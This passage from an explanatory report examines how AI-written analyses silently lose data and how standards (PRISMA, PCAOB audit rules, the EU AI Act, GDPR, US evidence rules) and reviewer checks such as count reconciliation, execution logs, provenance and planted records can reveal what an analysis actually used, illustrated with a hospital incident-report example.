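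This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because a marker would help any reader, human or machine, by showing where to look. Fu and colleagues call their account an initial hypothesis. Whatever the cause, the result is a practical reason for systems to mark a cut where it occurs, since an explicit note such as "1,400 reports not loaded" gives a later model something to find.

Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. This is a problem for anyone checking the scope of an analysis, because people are also likely to overlook a small loss, such as the 184 eyes in the ophthalmology reanalysis.

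Letting a model reason before it answered raised scores by only about 8% and used roughly 8,000 extra tokens. Some models may have been rewriting the whole text to find what was missing, which could work for a poem but would be impractical for 10,000 incident reports.

Models released since then probably score higher. But AbsenceBench is easier than most real reviews, because the model is given the complete original and told that something may be missing. A reviewer of the hospital's final report has neither advantage. The AI judges of clinical notes described earlier had the same weakness.

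### What people notice

Psychologists have shown that people have trouble with omissions too. In *Fault Trees*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) studied diagrams that engineers use to list the ways a system can fail. Their diagram of why a car might not start had six branches for specific causes, such as the battery or the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

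Some participants saw a version of the diagram with three of the specific branches removed. The causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have grown by the total share that people who saw the complete diagram gave those three branches.

| Branches removed | Participants | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|---|
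| None | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |

Participants adjusted their estimates, but by far too little. Most people know that a flat battery can stop a car from starting, yet when the diagram omitted the battery, participants spread most of its share over the branches they could see. The hospital's managers might do the same with a final report that divides incidents into falls, medication errors and equipment faults. If infections were missing from the data, the three categories would still add up to 100%, and the managers might not ask about infections.

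Edward Hirt and John Castellan (1988) offered a different interpretation in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*. The branches have vague boundaries, so someone who sees no ignition branch may count ignition faults under a related one. She would then give "all other problems" a low share without having forgotten the ignition. This probably explains part of the effect, in which case the table overstates how much people overlook. It is still a problem for a reviewer, since she would think the remaining categories cover more than they do.

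*The Illusion of Information Adequacy* (Hunter Gehlbach, Carly Robinson and Angus Fletcher, 2024) tested whether people notice that they have heard only one side of an argument. In the experiment, 1,261 Americans recruited online read about a fictional school that was running out of water and could either merge with another school or stay separate and hope for rain. A control group read the arguments for both options, and the other participants read the arguments for only one.

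Participants who read only half the arguments considered their information about as adequate as the control group considered theirs. They felt just as competent to decide and assumed that most other people would make the same decision. Most recommended the option their article favoured. Many of those who later read the other side were willing to change their minds, so they weren't simply being stubborn. Nothing in the first article had prompted them to ask what else there was to know.

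Someone who receives an AI-written summary is in a similar position. But the participants were members of the public deciding about an imaginary school, with nothing at stake and no way to look anything up. A reviewer whose job is to find faults would presumably be more suspicious.

### Do experts do better?

When Fischhoff and his colleagues gave an incomplete diagram to professional car mechanics, the mechanics also raised the share for "all other problems" too little. Knowing a field helps people think of missing causes, but evidently doesn't ensure that they will.

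A closer parallel comes from radiology, where specialists have worked for decades with software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (2004), Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues gave specialists a set of films with an unusually large number of cancers that the software had failed to mark. Specialists who had the software's output detected fewer cancers than those who worked without it, possibly because they took the absence of a mark as reassurance. They could have found the cancers themselves because they had the whole film in front of them, whereas the hospital's reviewer can't see the 2,400 missing incident reports.

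Experts may be better at noticing omissions when they know what a complete analysis would look like. In *Beyond fabrication*, AI agents worked on the research questions of unpublished conference papers, and the original authors assessed the results. The agents handled the engineering well, but the authors rejected both of the papers the agents produced. This is very little evidence, because there were only two papers and the authors were judging the science as a whole, not looking for missing data. Few reviewers will have done the same analysis themselves, but a head nurse who knows that her ward filed 40 incident reports in March can check that number against the final report if it gives a count for each ward.

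None of these experiments measured how many professionals notice when they receive an AI-written analysis with records removed and no mention of the removal. A hospital could test this cheaply by removing one ward from an export, having its AI system write the usual final report, and seeing whether any of the usual reviewers asked about the missing ward. Half of the reviewers could receive the same report with the number of incident reports for each ward added, to test whether the counts make the gap easier to spot.

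## What do professional standards and laws require analysts to disclose?

Because reviewers often overlook missing data, some professions require analysts to account for it. Health research standards go furthest, requiring analysts to report the number excluded at each step. The rules for auditors and intelligence analysts are strict about gaps in the data but require less disclosure to outside readers. Laws on AI mostly cover certain systems or decisions, and almost none would apply to a hospital that asks an AI agent a single question.

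### Medicine counts every exclusion

A systematic review collects all the studies on a question and draws a conclusion from them together. *The PRISMA 2020 Statement*, by Matthew Page and colleagues (2021), lists 27 items that should be reported in such a review. One is the selection process, "from the number of records identified in the search" to the studies included, ideally shown in a flow diagram.

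The hospital could fill in the later boxes of that diagram for its incident reports.

| Box in the diagram | Hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Reports sought | 10,000 |
| Reports not retrieved | 2,000 (600 missing from the export, 1,400 not loaded) |
| Reports assessed | 8,000 |
| Reports excluded, with reasons | 400 (blank field) |
| Included | 7,600 |

The losses must add up to the difference between two totals, so the numbers won't match if an author leaves one out. Readers can't check a sentence such as "the incident reports were analysed" in this way.

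The diagram starts with the number of records the search found, so it doesn't show any studies that a narrow search missed. Under PRISMA, reviewers should therefore also report every database they consulted, the date of the last search and the full search strategy, including filters, so that a librarian can repeat the search. They should also report how many records people excluded and how many an automation tool excluded, an item that predates current chatbots but applies well to them.

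The *RECORD Statement* (Benchimol et al., 2015) fits the hospital's data better than PRISMA, which is for reviews of published studies. It covers research on data that health services collect routinely. Under it, authors should describe how much of the database they could access and how they excluded people because of data quality, availability or linkage between files. Those items would cover all three of the hospital's losses.

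Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues (2020) published CONSORT-AI, a guideline for reporting trials of medical AI, in *Reporting Guidelines for Clinical Trial Reports for Interventions Involving Artificial Intelligence*. Ordinary trial reports state which patients could take part. Under CONSORT-AI, reports should also state the "inclusion and exclusion criteria at the level of the input data" and describe "how poor quality or unavailable input data were assessed and handled".

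The distinction matters when a patient qualifies for a trial but her data does not. Suppose 1,000 patients join a trial of software that reads eye scans, and 150 of their scans are too blurred to use. If the software reads 90% of the remaining 850 scans correctly, 765 patients get a correct reading. A report that gives only the 90% figure leaves out that this is 76.5% of the patients who joined.

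CONSORT-AI extends the 2010 edition of the general guideline for trials, which a 2025 edition has replaced. Both CONSORT-AI and PRISMA are voluntary unless a journal requires them. *Concordance of Randomised Controlled Trials for Artificial Intelligence Interventions with the CONSORT-AI Reporting Guidelines* (Martindale et al., 2024) examined 65 trials in 52 journals. Only three of the journals explicitly endorsed or required CONSORT-AI, and ten of the trials reported using it. The median trial still covered 90% of the items, probably because much of the list is ordinary good practice. Trial reports often omitted some items, including the version of the algorithm.

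Guidance for language models includes less about counts. *The TRIPOD-LLM Reporting Guideline for Studies Using Large Language Models* (Gallifant et al., 2025) asks health researchers to give the dates of the oldest and newest text in their data and their reasons for omitting any text. Cochrane, which publishes medical reviews, issued a joint position statement with three similar bodies in 2025. It holds human authors responsible for their reviews and asks them to report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements.

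A review could comply with that statement by disclosing that a chatbot screened the abstracts, but the reader still wouldn't know whether the chatbot received all of them or only those on the first page of results from each search. PRISMA's counts supply that information, so a review that uses AI needs to report both the counts and its use of AI.

### Audit requires a test, mostly out of public view

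An auditor works from records the company supplies, and the company may have reasons to leave some out. *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, therefore requires her to "test the accuracy and completeness of the information", or to test the company's controls over them. She must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for her purpose. If the company gives her a list of unpaid invoices, she can't use it to estimate bad debts until she has some evidence that it is complete.

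Researchers who follow PRISMA report how many records they had. Everyone who audits a US public company must find out whether they had the right number, which is a stronger duty than any the medical guidelines impose.

The PCAOB amended the standard in 2024 because auditors increasingly analyse whole ledgers with software. It says the changes are meant to make auditors who rely on such analysis less likely to sign a report without enough appropriate evidence. According to the Federal Register, the changes apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For companies that use the calendar year, the 2026 audit is the first affected.

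A new paragraph, .10A, covers data that the company received from someone else and then stored, such as customers' electronic orders. The auditor must understand where the data came from and how the company received, kept and processed it, and then test whether the company changed it or test the controls over that process. An agent that queries a central store such as Advana is in much the same position as the auditor.

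Audit firms found the paragraph hard to apply. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, told the regulator, the PCAOB, in a letter that some members worried they might not be able to comply (CAQ, 2025). The PCAOB later issued a policy statement on implementing the paragraph, and its staff published *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025), which is guidance and not a rule. If large firms with specialist staff had trouble establishing how stored data reached them, a hospital department will probably have more trouble.

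The PCAOB's documentation standard, *AS 1215*, requires an auditor's working papers to identify the items she inspected. If she sampled cheques, the papers might list the cheque numbers. If she inspected every item above a certain amount, they can describe the population and the cut-off instead. Her firm keeps the papers and the regulator can inspect them, but investors see only the published opinion, which doesn't include a count of what she examined. This arrangement depends on a regulator checking auditors' work, and nobody does that for an AI-written summary of incident reports.

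### Intelligence analysts describe their gaps in words

US intelligence analysts often can't calculate what fraction of the relevant material they considered, because they don't know how much exists. Nobody knows, for example, how many relevant conversations took place in a foreign ministry, so the entry for coverage would nearly always be "unknown". ODNI directs analysts to provide a description instead.

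*ICD 203* requires analysis to draw on all available sources of intelligence, and it requires agencies to "identify and address critical information gaps". Analytic products should note the causes of uncertainty, such as the "type, currency, and amount of information", and explain how the uncertainty affects the analysis. An analyst who has only two reports on a weapons programme, both three years old, should therefore tell the reader so and lower her confidence.

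The directive *ICD 206* treats citations and source summaries as separate devices, and it also allows analysts to describe a source's access, possible bias and expertise. Neither directive calls for analysts to state how many reports they opened or how many reports in their search results they ignored.

The two directives bind the intelligence agencies and implement a law that Congress passed in 2004 after the September 11 attacks. Their advantage over the medical guidelines is that they require analysts to connect missing information to the conclusion. A medical review can record 2,000 missing reports in a PRISMA diagram on page 4 and still not account for them in its conclusion on page 20. The directives' disadvantage is that analysts can satisfy them with vague phrases such as "limited reporting", which might mean two documents or two hundred. A language model can produce such phrases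 whether or not it has any information about what it missed.

If the hospital adopted both approaches, its final report would give the counts and add a sentence such as "Severe cases may be underrepresented, because the legal department keeps some of them". A directive could not supply that sentence, because writing it requires knowing about the legal department.

### The EU AI Act regulates systems, and not yet

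The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. These include software for recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act defines input data as data that a system is given or acquires directly, and on which it bases its output. This is close to what this report calls delivered data.

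Three articles are relevant to scope. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow "the automatic recording of events" in logs. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to include specifications for the input data where appropriate. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to ensure that input data is "relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the intended purpose", to the extent that the deployer controls that data.

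Article 26 sets a standard for the data a system uses. A bank that scored loan applicants from incomplete files would have trouble showing that its data was representative without knowing what the files lacked. But the article does not require the bank to tell applicants how much of that data the system used.

The logging duty is also loose. Article 12 generally requires logs of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it leaves the details open, so a log could comply without recording how many rows a program loaded. The article sets a specific minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a public place. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, the reference database that the system checked, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Even this minimum omits the input data from searches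 that found no match, although the system used that data too.

Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Breaking the rules for deployers can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An organisation that buys a recruitment system today may already get some of the required features because its supplier is preparing for the deadline, but the buyer can't yet demand them under the Act.

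The hospital's question about incident reports would probably stay outside the high-risk rules even after 2028, because the system produces a statistic for managers and does not decide which patient to treat first.

### A phone contract and the right to an explanation

European data protection law gives people affected by an automated decision a right to know which data the analysis used. The EU Court of Justice considered such a decision in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract of ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. She asked Dun & Bradstreet for an explanation, and the company resisted, citing trade secrets.

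The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles someone in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court read this as a right to learn "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

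The words "actually applied" matter most for data scope. A general account of how the company calculates scores would not satisfy that requirement if her own score came from an old address or someone else's debt.

The Court held that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally ruled out access where it would endanger a business secret, but the Court held that a member state can't decide the matter in advance. The ruling doesn't settle how much secrecy an analyst may claim in other settings.

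The judgment is binding across the EU and applies now, unlike the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. However, it covers only decisions that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement and that affect someone legally or in a similarly serious way. The explanation it requires also covers only data that the company used, and a customer may have been turned down because the company left something out, such as a loan she repaid. The GDPR separately entitles her to a copy of the personal data that the company holds on her, so she could look for omissions by comparing that copy with the explanation. Data that the company never obtained would not appear in either.

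A patient could not use this right to find out how the hospital calculated its 2%. The figure is not a decision about her.

### What US courts ask of an expert, and of a machine

An expert witness in a US federal civil case must disclose more than most people who use AI at work. Civil Rule 26 requires her report to include the "facts or data considered" in forming her opinions. *Rule 26 Expert Discovery* (2026), a US law firm's article published by Scarinci Hollenbeck, explains that courts read this phrase broadly, so it covers material she considered but neither cited nor consciously relied on. The phrase can also cover her prompts to an AI system, the files she uploaded and the answers she received. One court treated a prompt used to filter documents much like a search protocol.

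If an expert gave an AI system 8,000 incident reports and its code dropped 400, the other side could therefore ask about all 8,000. The rule does not require her to list the 2,000 reports that never reached her, but an opposing lawyer can question her about them. What she has "considered" is less clear when an agent opens files she never sees. A court could find that the agent acted for her, or that she considered only its summary.

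The rule protects drafts of an expert's report, and lawyers now argue over whether that includes a draft written by AI. According to Scarinci Hollenbeck, the courts ask whether the expert took a substantial part in the work or just adopted facts, analysis or conclusions that the AI supplied.

A different rule, Evidence Rule 702, governs whether a court admits the expert's opinion, and it requires the opinion to be based on sufficient facts or data. The rule does not clearly apply when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert. In an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

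Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close that gap by applying the same tests to the machine. The advisory committee that drafts the evidence rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A lawyers' association objected that the rule might catch routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others feared that poorer litigants could not afford the technical experts it would require.

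A year later the committee declined to move the rule forward. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised draft that replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and would now normally require an expert. Some commenters had told the committee that there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem was already arising, especially in criminal cases.

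Under the draft note that accompanies the rule, courts should consider whether the inputs are sufficient to make the output valid. They should also review "what records the system keeps, what is deleted", and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A judge who followed the note could ask for the machine record of a run. But the note's only example of an input is training data, so a court might examine how a developer built the model without ever asking which of the case files the model read.

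Proposed Rule 707 currently imposes no obligations, and its prospects are poor. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible date more than three years away. When the committee heard from outside experts on 15 October, they struggled to separate AI-generated evidence from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By early November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

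Ontario may be the first to require such disclosure. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), written by a member of the subcommittee that worked on the proposal, describes draft civil rules that would require parties to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts. In November 2026 the draft rules were awaiting approval by the province's attorney general. The Toronto Lawyers' Association had argued that the existing rules could already cover such evidence. The prompts would show what a user asked for, but unless the parties also disclose the uploaded files, the court will still not know what data the system had.

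### The tax agency's missing paperwork

The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to document an impact assessment for each high-impact use of AI, covering its purpose, the quality of its data and its possible effects. Agencies were given a year to comply, after which they must safely stop using any AI function that does not meet the requirements.

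In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reported on data documentation for AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which had 225 AI uses in its inventory at the end of 2025. The inspector general examined five high-impact uses that help the agency decide which cases to work on. Only one had documents describing how staff had tested the data. The other four "did not have any testing documentation", according to the report as quoted in FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*.

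Two of the five also lacked a documented impact assessment, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting. The IRS had completed the other three assessments under guidance issued before the memorandum.

IRS managers and data scientists told the inspector general that their teams had checked the data and judged it fit for use. That may well be true, and the finding does not show that the data was bad. But without paperwork, a taxpayer or reviewer can't tell whether the four checks were done carefully or at all, and new staff can't repeat them. Five uses out of 225 are also too few to describe the whole agency, though all five were of the kind subject to the strictest rules.

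All five draw on one central store, the Compliance Data Warehouse. Its internal web page advises users not to rely on the warehouse in place of the source systems for operational decisions. Choosing which taxpayers' cases to pursue looks very much like such a decision, so someone should at least have compared the warehouse with those systems and recorded the result.

Managers in the research division explained that they had not made standard documentation a priority, though they conceded it would help. They also said that the Treasury had still given them no guidance on the memorandum as of July 2026. The IRS accepted both of the inspector general's recommendations. It reported that it had introduced a standard process on 13 July for evaluating data quality and would finish the missing impact assessments by November.

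The IRS had adopted its own AI governance policy in February. The policy provides for independent reviews of every high-impact use, but it lets a senior official certify pilot projects that skip one or more of the minimum practices. This exemption is reasonable for a short trial, but it would become a problem if a pilot started to influence real cases and nobody reviewed the certification again.

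### Who has to disclose the scope of a one-off analysis?

The hospital's managers could ask an agent what share of incidents were severe and put the 2% in a board paper without breaking any of these rules, because the analysis isn't a systematic review, an audit or evidence in a lawsuit. If they published it as research, a journal might require them to follow the RECORD items, and if an expert witness considered the figure in a federal civil case, Rule 26 would cover it. Otherwise, only the hospital's own policies, its contracts or a local rule on how hospitals report incidents could require the managers to state the analysis's scope.

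A rule that covers an organisation may still miss a quick analysis done there. Inventories and impact assessments suit systems that run for years, but a tool written as quickly as the VA's contract script can finish its work before anyone adds it to an inventory.

PRISMA-style counts would be the easiest of these requirements to adopt, since they need no regulator and fit in five lines. They would also need a check like the auditor's completeness test, because otherwise the count might start at 9,400, after some of the data had already been left out.

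In the table, "general" means that a rule requires a description of the data or a judgement about it, but not a count or a list.

| Rule | Requested data | Delivered data | Used data | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMA 2020 | Sources, search strategy and number of records found | Number retrieved and assessed | Number included, with reasons for exclusions | Voluntary, though journals may require it |
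| RECORD | General: extent of access to the database | Filtering by quality, availability and linkage | How the authors selected the people studied | Voluntary, though journals may require it |
| CONSORT-AI | Criteria for patients and for input data | How researchers acquired and selected the inputs | Handling of poor or unavailable inputs | Voluntary; few journals require it |
| AS 1105 and AS 1215 | Test of completeness, or of the controls over it | Test of accuracy, or of the controls over it | Items inspected, in private working papers | Binds auditors of US public companies |
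| ICD 203 and 206 | General: critical gaps | General: quality of sources | Citations, plus a general description | Binds US intelligence agencies |
| EU AI Act | Nothing specific | General: input specifications, representative data | Logs, with set contents only for remote biometric identification | Will bind high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, as read in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Nothing specific | A copy of the personal data held, on request | Which personal data the decision used, and how | Binds now, for automated decisions about a person |
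| US Civil Rule 26 | Nothing specific | Facts or data the expert considered | Included in what she considered | Binds expert witnesses who must file a report in federal civil cases |
| Draft US Evidence Rule 707 | General: sufficient facts or data | General: sufficient inputs | General: records kept and deleted | Not in force |
| OMB M-25-21 | Nothing specific | General: data quality | Nothing specific | Binds US federal agencies, for high-impact uses |

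## How can a reviewer check which data were actually used?

The hospital's reviewer could discover within an hour, by counting, that 2,400 incident reports are missing. Finding out whether the 2% figure came from the other 7,600 takes longer, and she may have to rerun the analysis many times. The checks below start with the easiest, and she can stop when the remaining doubt is too small to change the hospital's decision.

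### Reconciling the counts

The reviewer first needs a total that doesn't come from the analysis. Someone with access to the incident-reporting system can count the reports there for the same dates and wards as the question. The reviewer then gets the number of reports at each later stage and writes down a reason for every drop.

| Stage | Reports | Lost | Reason for the loss | Source of the number |
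|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-reporting system | 10,000 | | | Count run in the system itself |
| Export file | 9,400 | 600 | Missing from the export | Row count of the file |
| Loaded by the AI system | 8,000 | 1,400 | Loader stopped early | Row count after loading |
| Used in the calculation | 7,600 | 400 | No entry for extra days | Row count after the filter |

As in a PRISMA diagram, the losses have to add up to the full number, here 2,400 reports. If they came to only 2,350, she would have to look for the other 50.

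Even when the totals match, a join may have dropped some reports and duplicated others, so a reviewer should count distinct report numbers. It is better to compare the report numbers in the source system with those in the final dataset, because this identifies every missing report. Counts by month can help her find out why reports are missing. A loss of 200 reports every month suggests a rule that excludes a certain kind of report, while a loss of nearly all the reports from the last quarter suggests that something stopped working.

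The reviewer can use sums to detect altered values. She can add up the extra days for the same 7,600 reports in the source system and in the loaded table. If the first total is 9,000 and the second is 7,400, the AI system has misread some entries, perhaps by cutting "12" to "1".

Some mismatches are harmless. If the source system counts reports by filing date and the export uses the incident date, a fall on 31 December that a nurse reported on 2 January will be in only one of the two totals.

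A reviewer can use reconciliation to check which records were in the dataset, but not how the system classified them, how much of their text it read, or whether extra days are a good measure of severity. She also can't use it to find incidents that nobody reported.

### Reading the execution log

A reviewer can check an agent's final report, which is its own account of what it did, against an *execution log*, the machine record of what it opened, ran and received. The reviewer should ask for a log before the run, because the system may not keep one otherwise and the EU's logging duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply.

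| What to look for | Entry in the hospital's log | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened | The export file and no others | The agent did not look for reports elsewhere |
| Rows returned | 8,000 from a file of 9,400 | 1,400 reports never reached the calculation |
| Cut-off messages | "Row limit reached" | Why the loader stopped |
| Queries and filters | Keep rows with an entry for extra days; severe means 3 or more | Which reports the code excluded and how it treated the boundary |

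A reviewer can search the log for words such as "limit", "truncated", "skipped" and "next page" to find many of the messages about cut-off data without reading every line. Comparing the number of rows before and after each command will reveal losses that produced no message.

Logs also help AI reviewers, as in the experiment where an auditor's correct verdicts rose from 51% to 74% when it received them. But some records in a log are more reliable than others. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, distinguishes records by their origin. The software that runs the agent writes some automatically, and a person or another model infers others afterwards. The weakest are the agent's own declarations, such as a citation or a stated reason for an action. Any written reasoning in the log is also text the model produced, not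 an observation of how it reached its answer. If the reasoning mentions 9,400 reports but the log shows that the loader returned 8,000, the reviewer should use the loader's figure.

A record that the agent opened a file does not prove that the agent read all of it or that its contents affected the result. The software may have displayed only the first few lines. The code may have loaded the whole file and then computed the result from a different table. Even if all the text reached the model, the model may have ignored it or might have given the same answer without it. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish using an input from depending on it. Software can record use as it happens, but establishing dependence generally requires removing the input, replaying the run or tracking how information moved through the run.

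The log is more conclusive about a file that the agent never opened. The agent is very unlikely to have used the file's contents unless it got them some other way, such as from a search preview or its memory of an earlier session.

Someone could also edit a log after the run. Wang and colleagues found that the descriptions of the systems they reviewed didn't mention signing or any other protection against tampering. Tampering is a small concern if the hospital runs its own system and has no reason to mislead itself. But if a supplier sends both the analysis and the log, the reviewer has to trust the supplier for both.

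### Tracing a result back to its records

A log lists events in order, and a reviewer may have to read thousands of them to find the few behind one number. *Provenance* is a record of which inputs produced a given output, and through which steps. Database researchers worked out much of the theory before language models existed. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) showed that a question about the source of an answer can mean two different things.

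Take a table with three incident reports.

| Report | Ward | Extra days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | W01 | 0 |
| 2 | W02 | 3 |
| 3 | W02 | 3 |

A query for wards that had a severe incident, meaning at least three extra days, returns W02. *Why-provenance* is the source data that influenced whether this answer exists. Here it is reports 2 and 3, either of which would have been enough on its own. *Where-provenance* is the place the database copied the text "W02" from, which here is the ward column in the rows for those two reports.

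If the reviewer suspects that W02 doesn't belong in the answer, she can use why-provenance to find the two reports and check whether the patients really stayed three extra days. If she suspects that someone typed the wrong ward code, she can use where-provenance to find the cell it came from. She needs the extra-days column only for the first check, since nothing in the answer came from that column. *Provenance in Databases*, a later survey by Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), also covers *how-provenance*, which describes how the rows combined, for example whether the answer needed both reports or just one.

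Report 1 is not in the provenance of "W02". If ward W03 had a severe incident and its report never reached the table, the provenance of "W02" would be the same. The reviewer still needs the count from the source system to find such a gap.

Most analyses involve more than one query. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes such chains of steps with three basic elements. An *entity* is a piece of data, an *activity* is something that happened to it, and an *agent* is the person or software responsible. For the hospital, the 8,000 loaded reports are an entity. The cleaning step is an activity that used this entity and generated another, the table of 7,600. A second activity used that table and generated the 2% figure. A reviewer can start at that figure and follow the links back to the export.

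PROV's "agent" can be any person or program, and the standard has no specific way to record prompts or calls to a model. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds one. A programmer puts one line of code above each tool that an AI agent can call, and the software automatically records the tool's inputs and outputs. A wrapper around the language model records its prompts and responses.

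Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. The printer builds a part layer by layer. After each layer, a physics model scores the options for the next one, and an AI agent chooses among them based partly on its earlier decisions. One bad choice can therefore affect thousands of later layers. The provenance record lets an engineer trace a faulty layer back to the decision, prompt and sensor readings behind it. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. They did not measure how often people find the right cause using such records.

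Provenance is easy to record if someone sets it up beforehand, but a reviewer generally can't add it to a run that has finished. The available systems are also hard to compare. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that tests the complete chain from source to conclusion. They may have missed one, because they chose the works they reviewed by following citations from 15 starting points, and no independent second person checked their judgements.

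### Planting known records

A reviewer who can't get a log can test the system from outside. She copies the data, adds records whose correct treatment she knows, runs the same analysis on the copy and checks which of the added records it found. The share it found is called *recall*.

Suppose she adds 20 invented incident reports, all clearly severe, to a copy of the export. She puts five at the beginning of the file, ten in the middle and five at the end. The number of severe cases then rises from 152 to 167, so the system found 15 of the 20, a recall of 75%. Because 20 is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 51% to 91%. Even if the system had found all 20, its true recall could plausibly be as low as 83%.

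She can learn more from the positions of the missing reports than from the percentage. If the five missed reports are the five at the end of the file, chance is a very poor explanation, because five random misses would be exactly those five only about once in 15,500 times. She can conclude that the system doesn't reach the end of the file, and she can look for a row limit. One clause planted on page 30 of a long contract would have exposed the 10,000-character cutoff in the VA's script in the same way.

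Planted records work best when they match the ways in which data tends to disappear. For the hospital, a useful set would include:

- a report with exactly three extra days, to test the boundary;
- a report with the ward code "W-03" instead of "W03";
- a report with a blank in a column that the analysis doesn't need;
- the same report twice, which should count once;
- a report with two extra days, which should not count as severe.

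If the system reads free text, the reviewer can also put the decisive sentence at the end of a long description or in a picture inside a PDF.

Invented reports are often clearer than real ones, so the system may find 95% of them but a much smaller share of the genuine cases. An unusual invented word, such as the name of a device that doesn't exist, makes a planted report easy to recognise, but it may also make the model more likely to pick it out. Reports she adds to the export can't test the transfer from the source system to the export, where the hospital lost 600 reports. Testing that transfer would require putting fake reports in the source system, which is safe only if the hospital has a separate test version. Otherwise a nurse might act on an incident that never happened, or the fake reports might end up in the hospital's statistics.

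### Sampling what the analysis left out

Once the reviewer knows which reports are missing, she can read some of them. Lawyers routinely do this in lawsuits, where one side may have to search millions of emails and hand over the relevant ones. Software helps decide which emails people should read, and the rest go into a discard pile. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, an article from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, defines an *elusion test* as a random sample of that pile. The share of relevant documents in the sample gives an estimate of how many the search missed.

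Courts sometimes order a party to review a sample of the documents that the search terms did not match. In O2COOL v. Deal Genius, a US case reported by FindLaw, the court ordered Deal Genius in January 2023 to do this and to repeat part of its search. Deal Genius produced 54 documents in March, and the two sides then disputed whether it had met the sampling requirement.

The reviewer draws 300 of the hospital's 2,400 unused reports at random and has a nurse classify them, which would take 15 hours at three minutes each. If 5% of the unused reports are severe, the sample should contain about 15 severe reports.

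| Severe cases in the sample of 300 | Likely rate among the 2,400 | Likely rate among all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | About 3% to 8% | About 2.2% to 3.5% |
| None | Below about 1% | About 1.5% to 1.8% |

Before she drew the sample, the true rate could have been from 1.52% to 25.52%. After two days of reading, the range is little more than one percentage point wide. The published 2% is too low if she finds 15 severe cases and somewhat too high if she finds none. Both conclusions hold at 95% confidence, provided the system classified the 7,600 reports correctly.

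She should also record why each sampled report was missing. A proportional sample would contain 75 reports that never reached the export, 175 that the system didn't load and 50 with a blank field. If all 15 severe cases were among the 75 that never reached the export, the problem would be the export, and the hospital should recover the 600 reports missing from it before the others.

A low rate of relevant documents in the discard pile can be misleading when the pile is large. Suppose a company hands over 5,000 relevant emails and discards a million. If 1% of the discards are relevant, it has missed 10,000, and its recall is only a third. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that testing only the discard pile can also overestimate recall, because people or software may have wrongly rejected relevant documents during review. The article recommends also sampling the documents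 that reviewers coded as relevant and those they coded as irrelevant.

The hospital's system classified 7,448 of the reports it used as not severe. If a nurse reads 300 of those and finds that three are severe, the system has probably misclassified about 74 severe cases in total. That is a large error compared with the 152 it found, and counting missing records would not have revealed it.

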